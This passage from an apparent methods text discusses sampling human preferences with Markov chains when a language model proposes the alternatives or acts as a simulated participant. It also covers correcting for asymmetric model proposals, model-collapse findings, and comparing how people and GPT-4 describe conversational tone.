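### Can a model write the proposals?

A model could write the alternatives while people do all the choosing. It would draft a variation of the current reply to the biopsy report, and a participant would pick the better of the two. But the model's proposals, like people's edits, are unlikely to be symmetric.

Suppose the model proposes a soothing version of a plain reply on 40% of steps, but a plain version of a soothing reply on only 10%. People choose the plain reply two times out of three. The flows between the two replies cancel when

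(share of plain) × 0.4 × ⅓ = (share of soothing) × 0.1 × ⅔,

which makes the soothing share twice as large as the plain one. The soothing reply therefore gets 67% of the samples, although people prefer the plain one two to one.

The program can correct this before anyone sees the proposals. Let q(x→y) be the probability that the model proposes y when the current reply is x. The program shows y to a participant with probability

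min(1, q(y→x) / q(x→y))

and otherwise records the current reply again. In the example, it would throw away three quarters of the soothing proposals. Both changes would then reach participants on 10% of steps, and the plain reply would get the 67% it deserves. The correction doesn't use up any human judgements, though the chain needs more steps.

The difficulty is calculating q. A program with access to the model's probabilities can work out how likely the model was to write a particular text, but not if the model reasons before it writes, because the program would then have to add up the probabilities for every line of reasoning that could lead to the same text. Long replies also produce extreme ratios. If each of 100 words is 5% more likely in one direction than the other, the ratio is about 131 to 1, and the program would reject more than 99% of the proposals in that direction.

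A simpler option is to have the model write a large collection of replies beforehand and link each one to the same number of others, as Hsu and colleagues did with photographs. The model's habits then can't make the chain move more easily in one direction, but they still determine which replies exist, and near-copies would still count several times.

A model could also turn slider positions into text, for example by writing a reply for each level of warmth. But it might leave out the survival figures whenever it writes a warmer reply, and participants who wanted the figures would then seem to dislike warmth. The program should save each reply so returning the slider to the same position brings back the same text.

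Yan and colleagues showed with their gatekeeper that a neural network can propose faces to real participants if the researchers correct for its preferences. The closest trial with text may be *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), in which hundreds of people and AI agents took part in chains that produced pieces of writing. The researchers varied which tasks went to people and which to AI to test how the division of labour affects the writing, not whether the samples match readers' preferences. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI agents passed a text along a chain and people judged only the result, so their judgements could not stop the text from drifting towards what the models tend to write.

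### Simulated participants

Letting a model do the choosing too would be much cheaper. Whether this is reasonable depends on how well models reproduce the whole range of people's judgements. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested 85 models trained with different amounts of computing power and 35 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models predicted how groups of people had answered the World Values Survey, what participants had chosen in psychology experiments, and how Americans in a long-running study would answer its latest round.

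More computing power improved the predictions in all three areas, steadily enough to suggest that even larger models will do better on most of these tasks. Predictions improved more slowly for groups that appear less often in English web text. In the psychology experiments, larger models didn't get better at matching certain human tendencies, such as risk aversion, and they weren't clearly better even after fine-tuning on the data.

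Ziems and colleagues also point to earlier findings that even the best models understate how much people's opinions differ, and that training a model to be an assistant makes this worse. In a chain, understating these differences is like having a larger γ. Suppose 70% of people hold one view and 30% hold another. A model that exaggerates the majority's lead as much as a γ of 3 reduces the minority's share to 0.3³/(0.3³ + 0.7³), or about 7%.

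Running the chain for a million steps would give a very precise estimate of the 7%, but that wouldn't make the estimate accurate, and a reader might confuse the two. The chain measures how the model answers under a particular prompt. If the prompt asks it to answer as a retired nurse from Ohio, the chain measures the model's prediction of what such a person would choose. Only answers from real people who fit that description can show whether the prediction is right.

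Training an AI system on these samples could also pass one model's tendencies on to the next. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, studied a chain of this kind over ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For each generation, they trained a new copy of the original model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. In the earlier experiments on GPT-4, the model stayed the same and only the prompts changed. Rare forms disappeared before common ones in the chain of trained models. A measure of how consistently similar meanings were expressed in similar sentence structures rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

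The decline stopped when the researchers kept only the 70% of passages that scored best on tests such as answering questions about the text, but not when they kept a random 70%. This suggests that some outside check on the samples is important, though the result isn't evidence about human judges because another model did the scoring.

Simulated participants are still useful for rehearsing an experiment. A researcher could use them to find mistakes in the program, try different proposal widths and roughly estimate the burn-in before paying human participants.

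### The same chain on people and on a model

Researchers can also use the chains to study how a model differs from people. Huang, van Rijn and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs*, ran the same chain with 955 people in the UK and with GPT-4. One participant read a sentence and described its tone in one word they chose. The next saw only that word and wrote a sentence in that tone, and a third described the tone of the new sentence. This is Gibbs sampling with two dimensions, the sentence and the tone, and it needs no sliders or list of tones.

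Each side produced 4,500 descriptions of tone:

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Excited" | 2.8% | 24.7% |
| "Grateful" | 4.0% | 10.8% |
| Variety of tones (entropy) | 5.48 bits | 3.10 bits |

The entropy for people equals that of about 45 equally common tones, and GPT-4's equals that of about nine. Some of this gap probably arises because the human data came from many people and the GPT-4 data from a single model. GPT-4 may also have answered more deterministically, as Cui and Yu found with some later models. The researchers didn't vary the prompt or the temperature, so they couldn't tell how much these settings mattered.

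A second experiment by Huang and colleagues helps with this problem. In it, 275 other people and GPT-4 rated how well each of 40 tones fitted each of 80 sentences, half written by people and half by GPT-4. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.89 for "joyful" but only 0.30 for "proud". A habit of overusing the word "excited" can't explain this difference, because both sides rated every tone for every sentence. The tones and sentences came from the chains, and the ratings showed where people and GPT-4 understood them differently.

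*Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (2024) made a similar comparison with pictures. Some chains used only pictures, while others alternated between pictures and descriptions. Adding descriptions had a significant effect on how abstract the results became for people, but much less effect for GPT-4.

A developer could use the same approach for the biopsy report by running one chain in which patients choose between replies and another in which the assistant chooses. If a proposer offers some replies more often than others, whatever the current reply is, this bias multiplies a given reply's share by the same factor in both chains. Dividing the patients' share of each reply by the assistant's cancels that factor, so the comparison can be more reliable than either set of samples alone.

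The ratios still depend on how consistently each side answers. A reversal is clearer evidence, because γ doesn't affect the order of the shares. Suppose the proposals are symmetric and both chains have settled. If patients' samples contain more plain replies than cautious ones and the assistant's contain more cautious ones, the assistant's choices favour a different reply from the one patients prefer.
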